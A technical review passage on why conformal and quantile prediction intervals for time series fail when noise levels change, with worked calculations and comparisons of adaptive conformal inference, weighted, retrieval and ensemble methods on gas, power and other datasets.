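A test can show that an interval forecaster misses too often, or that its misses cluster, but not why. When the noise level changes, the interval may keep the same width, or widen too late and then stay wide after the noise subsides. The noise may also be greater than any in the model's training data. These failures often occur together, and most of them cause clustered misses.

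### One width for calm and turbulent periods

Basic split conformal calibration uses the same margin whether the noise is low or high. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, tested this method on hourly air pollution at 12 locations and solar radiation at 50. Around a recurrent network's forecasts, nominal 90% split conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the pollution outcomes and 91.5% of the solar ones. But the intervals were exactly as wide for the tenth of forecasts with the largest errors as for the tenth with the smallest.

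Their own method sets the width from errors made in similar past situations. On the pollution data, its intervals were 2.3 times as wide for the tenth of cases with the largest errors as for the tenth with the smallest. On the solar data they were 21 times as wide, but many of the easiest hours there are probably at night. The two methods had similar average widths on the pollution data, 60.2 for theirs and 62.7 for the other, but their method had the better interval score, 92.4 against 112.6 (lower is better), so most of the gain came from making the intervals wider where errors were large and narrower elsewhere.

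In *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025) adapted the width of conformal intervals by scaling them with an estimate of the noise. For time series, they estimated the noise with a GARCH model. In their simulations, coverage stayed close to nominal, but the intervals could become noticeably wider when the noise estimate depended on many inputs.

### Width that lags behind the noise

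Suppose the noise is normal and its standard deviation jumps from 1 to 3. A 90% interval calibrated before the jump is ±1.645, which is only 0.548 of the new standard deviation. Coverage falls to 2Φ(0.548) − 1, or about 42%. It would be 73% if the standard deviation rose by half, 59% if it doubled and 16% if it rose eightfold.

A common remedy is a rolling calibration window, which keeps only the most recent errors, say the last 250. After the jump the window contains a mixture of old and new errors. If a share f of them is new and the window is large, the half-width c solves

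(1 − f)(2Φ(c) − 1) + f(2Φ(c/3) − 1) = 0.90

When a quarter of the errors are new, c is 2.65. This margin exceeds 99.2% of the old errors and 62.4% of the new ones, and 0.75 × 0.992 + 0.25 × 0.624 = 0.90. The interval therefore looks correctly calibrated over the window, but the next outcome comes from the noisy period and has only about a 62% chance of falling inside. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of new errors. The last column shows the interval's coverage if the noise were at its old level.

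| Share of window from noisy period | Half-width | Coverage at standard deviation 3 | Coverage at standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 42% | 90% |
| 10% | 1.93 | 48% | 95% |
| 25% | 2.65 | 62% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 3.85 | 80% | 99.99% |
| 75% | 4.50 | 87% | almost 100% |
| 100% | 4.93 | 90% | almost 100% |

Coverage averages about 74% while the window refreshes. With 250 errors in the window, the forecaster can expect about 65 misses in the first 250 periods after the jump instead of 25. A window of 50 errors would refresh five times as fast, but with so few errors its coverage varies by about four percentage points even when the noise is constant.

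Forecasting several steps ahead adds another delay. If the forecaster issues each interval ten days in advance, the intervals for the first ten days after the jump were fixed before it happened, and they cover about 42% of outcomes whatever the calibration method. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, compare this delay with how long the noise level persists. In the earlier example, where calm and noisy periods each have a 95% chance of continuing, their formula gives a 33% chance that the noise level ten periods ahead differs from today's. A forecaster who knows today's level exactly and sets the interval to match would cover 74% of outcomes ten periods ahead when today is calm, and 93% when today is noisy.

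A GARCH model reacts sooner than a rolling window because, as Cho and Matteson point out, it uses the size of each error. The 90% quantile in a window depends only on how many errors exceed it, so one enormous error moves it no more than one that is slightly too large. But GARCH also lags. Take a model with a = 0.1 and b = 0.85, as in the earlier example, and a long-run variance of 1. When the standard deviation jumps to 3, the true variance becomes 9, but the model's variance rises on average to only 1.8 after one period, 5.3 after ten, and 6.3 in the long run. It stays too low because the constant in the formula was estimated in the calm period. Coverage is at most 54% after one period and 79% after ten, and it can't average more than about 83% until the forecaster refits the model.

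Some delay in restoring coverage is unavoidable, even if the forecaster knows exactly when the change happened and discards all earlier errors. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, proves that with n errors since the change, the typical gap between the next interval's coverage and the nominal level shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the worst case, no method can shrink the gap at a faster rate. In Li's simulations of a large shift in the mean, the gap was still 3.5 percentage points at the 50th forecast.

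### Width that outlasts the shock

When the noise falls back to its old level, the rolling window is full of large errors and the interval is ±4.93, three times as wide as necessary. The table now applies from the bottom row up. When half the errors in the window come from the new, quieter period, the half-width is still 3.85, and when three quarters do, the interval still covers 99.2% of outcomes. Until the window has been completely replaced, the intervals are on average 2.2 times too wide. With a window of 250 errors, about three of the 250 outcomes in that time fall outside the interval, instead of 25.

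The excess coverage after the shock doesn't make up for the shortfall during it. Over both transitions the forecaster has about 68 misses in 500 periods instead of the expected 50, and nearly all of them fall in the turbulent half. An evaluator who checked only the second half might conclude that the method is too cautious.

El Halabi and Brandt simulated this sequence with a window of 250 errors. The standard deviation rose to between 1.5 and 8 times its original level for 800 periods, then returned to that level. Coverage dipped at each jump, and after the noise subsided the intervals were too wide and coverage was too high. This happened even though the method also adjusted its intervals after each outcome, depending on whether the interval had contained it.

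Models that estimate a variance can also overshoot when a forecaster refits them after the shock, because the data then include the shock and the new parameters imply more noise than the calm period has. Even with unchanged parameters, a GARCH variance takes time to fall.

### Noise levels the model has never seen

A model that learns quantiles from the inputs can widen its interval before any outcome falls outside it, but only if the training data show how the noise depends on those inputs. If every training case comes from a calm period, the model has to extrapolate to noisier periods.

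How a quantile model extrapolates depends on its form. A linear quantile regression extends its fitted lines beyond the data, with slopes that depend on small differences in noise during the calm period. A quantile regression forest can't predict beyond the range of its training outcomes, because its quantiles are taken from those outcomes. Suppose a forest is trained on 1,000 outcomes with standard deviation 1. The largest is likely to be about 3.2, so even if the forest used the most extreme outcomes as the ends of its interval, it would cover only about 72% of new outcomes after the standard deviation jumped to 3. Conformal calibration doesn't solve this, because the margin it adds is either infinite or no larger than the largest calibration error.

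The noise estimate can even move in the wrong direction. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) forecasts university admissions with 90% intervals whose widths depend on an estimate of local noise. The intervals were calibrated on 2024 and applied to 2025, when the admissions rules changed. In 2024 many more programmes than before had filled their quotas exactly, which the noise model treated as a sign of stability. For 2025 it predicted noise 19% smaller on average, and the average interval width fell from 65.6 to 51.2. But the average forecast error rose from 11.3 to 18.5, and coverage fell from 89.3% to 74.6%.

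Intervals of constant width covered more in the same test, 83.3% on average, but they were wider, at 62.2. They covered 92.0% in one fifth of the cases but only 65.8% in another, where the intervals scaled by the noise estimate covered 76.4%. The noise estimate therefore still helped to identify the riskier cases, even though it was wrong about the overall noise level.

### Misses that arrive together

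In the first ten periods after the noise level jumps from 1 to 3, the forecaster with a large window should expect nearly six misses instead of one. If misses were independent with probability 10%, the chance of five or more in ten periods would be less than 1 in 500.

The misses are also larger. With the interval still at ±1.645, a missed outcome lies on average 1.9 beyond the nearer end, up from 0.42 before the jump. There are also almost six times as many misses, so the expected distance outside the interval, counting hits as zero, is 26 times as large. The interval score rises from 4.1 to 25.3, about twice the 12.4 for the correct interval at the new noise level.

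Large misses that come close together matter to anyone who uses the interval to set a reserve. An electricity supplier that buys enough to meet the upper end of its demand forecast may cope with one shortfall every few weeks, but not with six in ten days, each several times the usual size. A shock can also affect many series at once. If a company trades gas and electricity, its intervals for both prices may fail on the same days, so a reserve that assumes independent misses would be too small.

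Misses can cluster without a sudden jump in the noise level. Cho and Matteson tested 80% intervals from Chronos, a time-series foundation model, for the flow of the Colorado River one to four days ahead. Average coverage was 82.2%, but coverage within runs of 100 consecutive forecasts was typically about nine percentage points away from 80%. It would have been about four points away if misses were independent.

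### Dutch gas prices, 2021 to 2023

Most of these failures appear in a study of European gas prices around the war in Ukraine, *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks* (Schlueter, Pappert and Neumann, 2024). It uses 3,123 daily prices, from September 2010 to January 2023, for gas delivered the following month at the Title Transfer Facility, the main Dutch trading hub. The standard deviation of the daily price change was 0.45 euros per megawatt-hour before July 2021 and 11.5 afterward, about 25 times as large.

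They compared seven ways of making 90% intervals over two test periods. The first has 165 forecasts from June 2021 to January 2022, which they call the shock. The second has 60 forecasts from late October 2022 to 20 January 2023, after the shock. (Their introduction dates the shock from summer 2022 to spring 2023, but the dates above come from their tables of results and fit the number of trading days.)

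Two of the models are distributional:

- ARMA-APARCH uses a linear formula in past prices and past errors for the mean. The next standard deviation is a constant plus multiples of the last standard deviation and of the last error's absolute size. The errors follow a skewed distribution with heavy tails.
- The copula model splits the joint distribution of successive values into the distribution of a single value and a function, the copula, that describes how successive values depend on each other. It assumes that the distribution of a single value never changes.

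The other five are neural networks that output the two ends of the interval directly. Two are multilayer perceptrons (basic networks without memory), two are temporal convolutional networks, which apply filters to stretches of past prices, and one is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a long memory. The researchers trained one network of each pair with the pinball loss and the other with the quality-driven loss, and they trained the LSTM with the pinball loss. They refitted the networks every ten days. They also tuned the quantile levels used in training, because a network might have to be trained for the 98% quantile to reach the 95% one.

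| Model | Coverage, shock | Width, shock | Interval score, shock | Coverage, after | Width, after | Interval score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA-APARCH | 83.6% | 14.8 | 27.0 | 88.3% | 27.1 | 42.3 |
| Copula | 58.2% | 10.7 | 36.7 | 83.3% | 25.1 | 38.6 |
| Perceptron, pinball | 83.6% | 19.1 | 33.4 | 88.5% | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| Perceptron, quality-driven | 90.7% | 22.1 | 30.3 | 97.8% | 61.6 | 64.5 |
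| Convolutional, pinball | 63.0% | 11.6 | 40.2 | 89.5% | 35.0 | 51.3 |
| Convolutional, quality-driven | 88.2% | 27.8 | 49.4 | 85.8% | 37.6 | 52.4 |
| LSTM, pinball | 27.4% | 15.8 | 262.6 | 89.5% | 36.2 | 48.2 |

During the shock, only one of the seven models, the perceptron trained on the quality-driven loss, reached the 90% coverage target. Schlueter and colleagues attribute the other models' low coverage to fitting them mainly on prices from before the shock. The copula model, which assumes every value has the same distribution, did worse than ARMA-APARCH, whose standard deviation rises after each large error.

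The LSTM failed mainly because it extrapolated poorly. Its intervals were slightly wider than those of ARMA-APARCH but covered only 27.4% of prices, compared with 83.6%, so many of them must have been in the wrong place. The pinball losses show that prices above the upper end accounted for nearly all of the total distance by which its intervals missed. The network apparently kept forecasting prices close to those it had seen while the market rose past them. Schlueter and colleagues tried extra inputs, larger networks and other changes, which helped only to some extent. When they added a rough copy of the 2022 price peak to the training data, the LSTM performed about as well as the other networks. This supports the diagnosis, but a forecaster could not have used this fix without knowing about the peak in advance.

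The ranking depends on the measure. During the shock, the quality-driven perceptron came first on coverage, the researchers' main criterion, while ARMA-APARCH came first on the interval score, with intervals a third narrower. After the shock, the perceptron's intervals were nearly three times as wide as before and had the worst score. The copula model had the best score but the lowest coverage. The pinball-trained convolutional network and the LSTM had coverage closest to 90%.

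The researchers conclude that the models overestimated the variance after the shock, but the coverage figures clearly support this only for the quality-driven perceptron. The other six models still covered less than 90%, so their intervals weren't too wide on average. Those intervals could still have been too wide on most days but missed a few large price moves.

Sixty forecasts are too few to settle such questions. Even if the misses were independent, a perfect 90% interval would miss ten or more times in 60 about 7% of the time, so the copula model's 83.3% is weak evidence against it. The perceptron's 97.8% is harder to attribute to chance, since a perfect interval would miss at most once in only about 1.4% of such samples. The interval scores are just as unreliable. The copula model's lead over ARMA-APARCH is 3.8 points per forecast, or 227 points in total. Each euro outside the interval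 adds a penalty of 20 points, so a single price about 11 euros further outside the copula model's interval would have erased the lead. That distance is about one standard deviation of the daily price change since July 2021.

The 165 forecasts during the shock give firmer evidence about the large failures, such as the LSTM's and the copula model's, but all come from a single episode. The study reports no test of when the misses occurred, so its figures don't show how strongly they clustered.

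### Power markets and interest rates after announced changes

Li examined nine changes in several markets, all on dates the authorities had announced in advance. For each change, Li kept the forecasting model and its 90% margin fixed from that date and counted how many of the following days the interval covered. Coverage was between 88.5% and 90% after four of the changes. The table shows the other five.

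| Change | Date | Days covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute settlement of electricity trades, New South Wales | October 2021 | 206 of 400 | 51.5% |
| US Federal Reserve decision (ten-year Treasury yield) | March 2022 | 264 of 400 | 66% |
| New real-time electricity market design, Texas | December 2025 | 90 of 117 | 77% |
| New pricing of power reserves, PJM (eastern United States) | October 2022 | 392 of 400 | 98% |
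| New administered cap on electricity prices, New South Wales | December 2022 | 396 of 400 | 99% |

In New South Wales, the intervals covered too few prices in the 400 days after October 2021. Those days run into November 2022 and include that year's surge in Australian electricity prices, so the new settlement rule probably explains little of the shortfall. By December 2022 the margin reflected errors from the surge, and the intervals were far too wide once prices calmed down. Intervals with a fixed margin can therefore fail after an announced change that did not cause the failure.

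The Texas case shows the limits of the normal calculation above. The standard deviation of the daily price rose by a factor of 2.6, from 13.6 to 35.8 dollars per megawatt-hour. If the forecast errors had been normal and had all grown by that factor, coverage would have fallen to about 47%, but it fell only to 77%. The 90% quantile of the absolute errors rose by only 4.89 dollars, which suggests that a few extreme prices caused much of the increase in the standard deviation. Rescaling the interval by the standard deviation would probably have made it much too wide for most days.

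## Can intervals be corrected while the noise is changing?

After the noise rises, an interval based on older errors is too narrow, and the forecaster can learn this only from new outcomes. Several methods therefore correct the interval each time an outcome arrives. Some change which quantile of the past errors determines the interval's width, and others change which past errors they use.

### A working miss rate

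Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from split conformal calibration but let the miss rate move. In each period the forecaster has a working miss rate α_t and issues the interval that calibration gives for that rate. If α_t is 0.06, the margin is the 94% quantile of the past absolute errors. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster updates the rate:

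α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − I_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, I_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a step size that the forecaster chooses. With a 90% coverage target, a hit raises the working rate by 0.1γ and a miss lowers it by 0.9γ, so nine hits cancel one miss. The interval is infinite if the working rate falls to zero or below, and empty if it rises above one.

The table shows ten periods of the rule with γ = 0.05. The calibration errors are a large sample from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the standard deviation of the noise jumps to 3 in period 3.

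| Period | Working miss rate | Margin | Forecast error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±1.64 | 0.4 | hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | ±1.62 | −1.1 | hit |
| 3 | 0.110 | ±1.60 | 2.9 | miss |
| 4 | 0.065 | ±1.85 | −4.2 | miss |
| 5 | 0.020 | ±2.33 | 1.7 | hit |
| 6 | 0.025 | ±2.24 | −3.6 | miss |
| 7 | −0.020 | infinite | 5.1 | hit |
| 8 | −0.015 | infinite | −0.8 | hit |
| 9 | −0.010 | infinite | 2.2 | hit |
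| 10 | −0.005 | infinite | −3.9 | hit |

The interval stays infinite in period 11, when the working rate is exactly zero, and in period 12 the margin is ±2.81. The correct margin at the new noise level is ±4.93. Fewer than one in a million of the errors from the calm period are that large, so no practical working rate gives the correct interval. If the noise stays high and the forecaster keeps the same calibration errors, the intervals switch between infinite and too narrow indefinitely. About three quarters of them are infinite and the finite ones miss about 39% of outcomes, so coverage still averages 90%.

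Gibbs and Candès avoid most of this by also updating the calibration errors, so the working rate only has to correct the coverage error that remains.

### What the long-run guarantee promises

Adding up the updates over T forecasts, of which M were misses, gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − M)

and therefore

M/T − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

The working rate can't go far below zero, because the interval is then infinite, the next outcome is a hit and the rate rises. It can't go far above one either, because the interval is then empty, the next outcome is a miss and the rate falls. A single step is smaller than γ, so the rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The difference between the observed miss rate and the target is then at most

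(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This proof makes no assumptions about the data. The outcomes can be dependent, the noise can change at any time, and an opponent can choose the outcomes.

The limit is loose at realistic sample sizes. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 and start at α₁ = 0.1, which gives a limit of 181/T. The miss rate is therefore guaranteed to be within only 36 percentage points of the target after 500 forecasts, and within 3.6 points after 5,000. Guaranteeing one point takes 18,100 forecasts, or about 72 years of trading days.

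The equation for M/T gives a tighter limit on undercoverage. Because the working rate never falls below −γ, the number of misses beyond the expected 10% can't exceed (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 21, or 4.2 percentage points after 500 forecasts. Overcoverage can't exceed 10 points, because the miss rate can't be negative.

The same sum applies to any stretch of the record, including a turbulent one. If the working rate is 0.1 when the turbulence begins and γ is 0.005, a spell of 100 forecasts can contain at most 31 misses instead of the expected 10, so coverage within the spell could be as low as 69%. With γ = 0.05, the limit is 13 misses. The limit also depends on the rate at the start of the spell. If the intervals were too wide during a preceding calm period and the rate had risen to 0.3, the limit with γ = 0.005 would be 71 misses in 100.

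None of this restricts the width of the intervals. Issuing nine infinite intervals and then an empty one would also meet the guarantee, and the update rule can produce nearly the same sequence. If a forecaster sets γ = 20 and starts at 0.1, a hit adds 2 to the working rate and a miss subtracts 18. If the first outcome is a hit, the rate rises to 2.1, the next interval is empty, and the following eight are infinite. If it is a miss, the following nine are infinite. In both cases the rate returns to 0.1 after ten periods with exactly one miss, whatever the data. The guarantee is strongest in this setting, allowing an error of at most 0.2 points after 500 forecasts, but the intervals are useless.

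Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, credit Bastani and colleagues with a similar objection, that the working rate may swing between much too high and much too low, so that coverage looks right only because opposite errors cancel. Gibbs and Candès report evidence that their later method doesn't behave this way on real data.

The guarantee no longer holds if software rules out infinite intervals. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited thirteen conformal prediction packages and found two that keep the working rate between fixed limits. In the example above, these limits would make the rate 0 instead of −0.020 after the miss in period 6. One hit would bring it back above zero, so the forecaster would issue one infinite interval instead of five, and the next miss could follow much sooner. On three drifting series, MAPIE,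 one of the two packages, missed 13.7%, 19.8% and 33.4% of outcomes, while the theorem's maximum is 10.6%. Without the limits, the miss rate was 10.1%. The two versions performed almost the same on independent data, which may be why ordinary tests didn't reveal the fault.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step reacts faster but makes the intervals less stable when nothing is changing. Suppose the noise is constant and the calibration errors are right, so the true coverage in each period is 1 − α_t. The working rate α_t then varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points when γ = 0.005 and 4.8 points when γ = 0.05. With the larger step, coverage of 85% or 95% in a given period is common.

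When the standard deviation jumps from 1 to 3 and the calibration errors stay the same, the smaller step takes about 50 periods to bring the working rate down to zero. During that time the intervals miss about 25 outcomes, so coverage is only about half. The larger step takes about five periods.

Gibbs and Candès have a theorem about the best step size γ for a simplified case in which the environment switches at random between a set of states and the forecaster never refits the model or the error quantiles. The best γ is √(2d), where d is the average change per period in the working rate that would give exactly 90% coverage. If d is 0.0002, the best γ is 0.02. Even with this step and ideal error quantiles, the theorem only guarantees that the typical gap between true coverage and the target is at most about 14 points. In practice they chose 0.005 because it kept the working rate fairly stable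 while still letting it follow visible shifts.

They tested it on the squared daily returns of 12 shares. A GARCH(1,1) model, refitted each day to the last 1,250 trading days, gave the point forecast, and its errors over those days gave the margin. They plotted coverage over 500-day windows for the four shares where a fixed miss rate failed most clearly. With the adaptive rate, coverage varied around 90% about as much as it would if misses were independent. With the fixed rate, it moved far from 90%, most visibly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

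This is evidence about turbulent periods, but a short failure can have little effect on coverage over a 500-day window. Twelve misses in a month of 20 trading days, instead of the expected two, would lower coverage over the window by only two percentage points.

The result also depends on dividing each error by the model's variance forecast, which already accounted for most of the change in noise. With undivided errors, coverage fluctuated much more, even with the adaptive rate, and a larger step only partly fixed this. The updating rule therefore works best as a correction to a model that already follows the noise.

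The rule can also help when the mix of cases changes. In a reconstruction of the 2020 US election night, Gibbs and Candès forecast Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone. Coverage from conformalized quantile regression with a fixed rate fell sharply whenever the time zone changed, while coverage from the adaptive version stayed near 90% over every run of 300 counties.

### Letting the data choose the step

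A forecaster can run several step sizes side by side and give more weight to those that have done well. Gibbs and Candès use eight, from 0.001 to 0.128, and call the method dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference. Each step size has its own working rate. After each outcome, the forecaster

1. finds the highest miss rate whose interval would still have contained the outcome;
2. calculates the pinball loss between that rate and each of the eight working rates;
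3. multiplies each weight by exp(−2.76 × loss), where 2.76 is the value of their formula for a 90% target and eight candidates;
4. shares a thousandth of the total weight equally among the candidates;
5. updates the eight rates and uses their weighted average for the next interval.

Suppose an error is so large that only intervals with a miss rate of 0.02 or less would have contained it. A candidate with a working rate of 0.10 has a loss of 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, and its weight falls by 18%. A candidate that had already moved to 0.03 has a loss of 0.009, and its weight falls by 2%. During a volatile period, weight therefore moves to the candidates with larger step sizes, because their rates drop sooner. The fourth step keeps every candidate's weight above a minimum, so a candidate that did badly for years can regain weight quickly.

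AgACI, an earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues, also combines several step sizes but evaluates them on their whole history. Gibbs and Candès compared the two methods on simulated normal data whose mean alternated between −0.075 and 0.075, then between −1.5 and 1.5, then between the small values again. AgACI was slow to increase its step when the large shifts began and never reduced it after they ended, so its coverage errors were large throughout the last third of the data. AgACI was slightly better on stationary data, and the two were almost identical on data with a smoothly drifting mean. The size of the noise stayed constant in all three tests.

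Gibbs and Candès also prove an upper limit on the average loss over any stretch of a given length. This limit is more relevant to turbulent periods than the long-run guarantee, but it is too loose to be useful. The proof needs the largest step size to be slightly above 1, while their experiments used at most 0.128. For 500 periods the limit is then at least 0.7, compared with a perfect forecaster's average loss of 0.045. The method also gives up exact long-run coverage unless its settings decay over time, although the bias was small in their examples.

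The step can also shrink over time, for example in proportion to 1/√t. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* that such a step may react slowly to a late shift. A step that starts at 0.05 falls to 0.0025 after 400 periods, so a jump in noise at that point takes longer to correct than an early one would.

### Treating the interval as a control problem

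In 2023, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani introduced conformal PID control, which adjusts intervals with the same three-term design that engineers use to keep a room at a set temperature. The proportional term responds to the latest hit or miss, as in the basic rule. The integral term adds up past misses and widens the interval further if there have been too many for a long time. The third term is a separate model that forecasts the size of the next error from known patterns and changes the interval before any miss occurs. Stocker and colleagues give the example of errors that are always larger on Fridays.

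They illustrate the integral term with a forecaster whose coverage has been two points too low for 50 periods. That is one extra miss, while the number of misses in 50 independent forecasts typically varies by about two. The shortfall would have to be much longer or larger for the integral term to respond to more than chance.

The forecasting term can help most in a turbulent period, because the other two respond only after an interval has missed the outcome. But it needs the error sizes to follow a pattern, such as a season or volatility clustering.

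### Changing which errors count

Weighted conformal calibration gives recent errors more influence on the quantile. In the common version, an error k periods old has weight ρᵏ. The forecaster sorts the past errors by size and adds up their weights, starting with the smallest error. The margin is the error at which the running total reaches 90% of the total weight.

With ρ = 0.99, an error from 69 periods ago has half the weight of the newest, and errors since then make up half the total weight. In the earlier example where the standard deviation jumps from 1 to 3, coverage therefore recovers to about 62% after 29 periods and 80% after 69. A rolling window of 250 errors takes 63 and 125 periods to reach the same levels. But the weighted quantile is only about as precise as one from 200 equally weighted errors, however long the history is.

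Giving recent errors the most weight works poorly if the most relevant errors are old. Stocker and colleagues point out that a heatwave may resemble one from two years ago more than last week's weather. Some methods therefore weight past errors by how similar their circumstances were to the present. HopCPT does this with a neural network that retrieves past cases resembling the current one.

Xu and Xie's EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals) keeps a pool of recent errors without setting any data aside. The steps are:

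1. Train, say, 25 models, each on a random sample of the past data drawn with replacement.
2. Forecast each past value with only the models that did not train on it. A random sample leaves out any given value about 37% of the time, so this is about nine of the 25.
3. Collect the absolute errors of these forecasts.
4. Forecast the next value with all the models, and add a margin equal to the 90% quantile of the collected errors.
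5. After each batch of new outcomes, add the new errors to the pool and drop the oldest.

At any given time, EnbPI uses the same margin for every input, and its pool behaves like a rolling window. It therefore has the delay described earlier after a jump in noise.

Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI), also by Xu and Xie, replaces the pool's quantile with a forecast from a quantile regression forest. The forest is trained on past errors and estimates the quantiles of the next error from what the forecaster knows at the time. If large errors tend to follow large errors, the forest can widen the interval after the first large error. A later version uses a transformer network instead of the forest. Like any model that learns quantiles, SPCI still has to extrapolate if the noise rises beyond anything in its training data.

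### Simulated and real comparisons

Stocker and colleagues compared these methods at a 90% target on four simulated processes. In each series of 900 values, they fitted a simple autoregression to the first 300, calibrated on the next 300 and tested on the last 300. They repeated this 50 times. The simulation did not include SPCI, PID control or the automatic step sizes.

Plain split conformal calibration, the weighted versions, EnbPI and adaptive conformal inference all covered close to 90% on the three stationary processes (an autoregression, an autoregression with moving-average errors, and a process with changing variance). The exception was a version that permutes blocks of the data, which covered too little on all three. EnbPI had the widest intervals.

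In the fourth process, the mean rose by one standard deviation at the first test value. Coverage fell to about 84% with plain calibration, to 81% to 84% with the block version, and to 81% with a window of the last 50 calibration errors. Stocker and colleagues report coverage at or near 90% for adaptive conformal inference at all three step sizes, for EnbPI, and for weights that declined exponentially or linearly.

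Some of the successes don't fit the set-up as described. The exponential and linear weights apply to the 300 calibration errors, all from before the shift, and no weighting of those errors can reveal that the mean has moved. The smallest step size, 0.001, should not have worked either. By the earlier equation, the working rate falls by only 0.001 for each extra miss, so starting from a miss rate of 16%, average coverage over 300 forecasts should rise only to about 85%. The code may have refreshed the calibration errors during the test. These discrepancies make the ranking of the remedies less trustworthy than the finding that plain calibration fails.

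The comparison also says little about changing noise, because the only shift was in the mean and coverage was an average over the whole test period. Their process with changing variance has the formula

variance = 0.4 + 0.5 × (last value)²

By a rough calculation for this process, a fixed margin of about ±1.4 covers 90% of outcomes overall. After a value of 2 or −2, the standard deviation of the next value is 1.55, and the same margin covers only about 64% of outcomes. Roughly one value in 30 is at least that far from zero. All the methods could reach 90% coverage on average without correcting this shortfall.

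Manokhin tested SPCI and EnbPI on strongly autocorrelated errors, where each error resembles the one before. At a 90% target, SPCI covered 85% and EnbPI 89%. Neither method guarantees coverage in finite samples of dependent data. Estimating the quantiles of the next error, as SPCI does, brings back the risk of undercoverage that affects learned quantiles in general.

Manokhin also used three real series: daily births in the United States, the daily flow of the Saugeen River in Canada and hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. Simple methods, such as repeating the last value, made forecasts up to seven days ahead for the daily series and 24 hours ahead for electricity. Plain split conformal calibration, repeated before each forecast using all the errors known by then, covered 91.0%, 91.3% and 90.8% of outcomes. With only the latest 200 errors, it covered 88.4% to 89.6%.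 A more elaborate method that models the dependence between errors at different horizons had about the same coverage, but its intervals were 1.6 to 3.1 times as wide.

Manokhin concludes that these series didn't need adaptive or weighted methods to reach the stated level. That holds for average coverage, but the audit doesn't report coverage during floods or heatwaves, when a margin based on the whole history is most likely to be too small.

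The number of past errors mattered more than the method. The forecasting package statsforecast uses two past errors per horizon by default, and its nominal 90% intervals covered 61% to 66% on the same forecasts. By the earlier rank argument, two errors can't support more than 67% coverage.

### Errors from similar situations

The retrieval method of Jin and colleagues takes its margin from past errors made in similar circumstances and then rescales it:

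1. Describe the current situation with a list of numbers, such as the forecasting network's internal summary of recent values.
2. Find the 64 most similar past situations and take their forecast errors.
3. Set the upper margin to the 95% quantile of the amounts by which outcomes exceeded their forecasts, counting the others as zero, and set the lower margin in the same way from the amounts by which they fell short.
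4. On a calibration set, divide each error by the margin retrieved for its side, and take the 90% quantile of these ratios.
5. Multiply both margins by that number.

If the forecast is 50, the retrieved margins are 20 above and 10 below, and the ratio is 1.1, the interval runs from 39 to 72.

They compared it with six other methods at a 90% target, though not with adaptive conformal inference. The table gives the coverage of intervals around a recurrent network's forecasts on four datasets. The last two columns give the average interval width for the tenth of forecasts with the largest errors, divided by the average width for the tenth with the smallest errors.

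| Method | Air pollution | Solar | Wind | Electricity | Width ratio, air | Width ratio, solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.2% | 91.5% | 90.2% | 95.2% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| EnbPI | 83.6% | 88.2% | 87.7% | 86.9% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| SPCI | 89.2% | 90.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Weights by recency | 88.9% | 89.2% | 89.9% | 91.1% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| HopCPT | 89.8% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
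| ResCP | 89.9% | 91.1% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Retrieval | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 2.3 | 20.9 |

EnbPI's coverage was too low on every dataset, although its intervals were the widest in the simulations by Stocker and colleagues. Jin and colleagues gave every method the same fixed forecasts, so their version of EnbPI may have run without its ensemble. Weighting by recency is much simpler than SPCI, but it had a better interval score than both SPCI and EnbPI on all four datasets. The retrieval method had the best score on each.

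Jin and colleagues also plotted coverage against the size of the forecast error, which comes closer to testing turbulent periods than the averages do. The retrieval method kept higher coverage than the others for the forecasts with the largest errors. The forecasts are grouped by errors known only afterward, so no method could reach 90% coverage in that group without covering too much in the others.

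The final rescaling mostly affects coverage. Removing it lowered coverage on the air pollution data from 90.4% to 88.7% but hardly changed the interval score (from 92.4 to 92.9). Using the same margin above and below the forecast left coverage almost unchanged but worsened the score to 96.4.

The method depends on having seen similar conditions before. Retrieved margins can't exceed the largest error on record, and the rescaling factor stays fixed after calibration, so when the noise rises to a new level, coverage recovers only after the record has collected enough new errors. If the 64 retrieved errors always include every error since the jump, half of them are new after 32 periods. For a jump in standard deviation from 1 to 3, coverage is then back to about 80%, which takes 69 periods with the exponential weights and 125 with the rolling window.

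## Do directly estimated intervals cover better than distributional ones?

Directly estimated intervals have no consistent coverage advantage in the most informative studies, which keep the point forecasts, or most of the network, fixed and change only the method that produces the interval. Other comparisons often change several things at once. The direct method may also have a newer network, more training data or better point forecasts, any of which can change its coverage. A distribution with the wrong shape hurts coverage, and calibration on held-out errors helps both kinds of interval.

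### One price forecast, three interval methods

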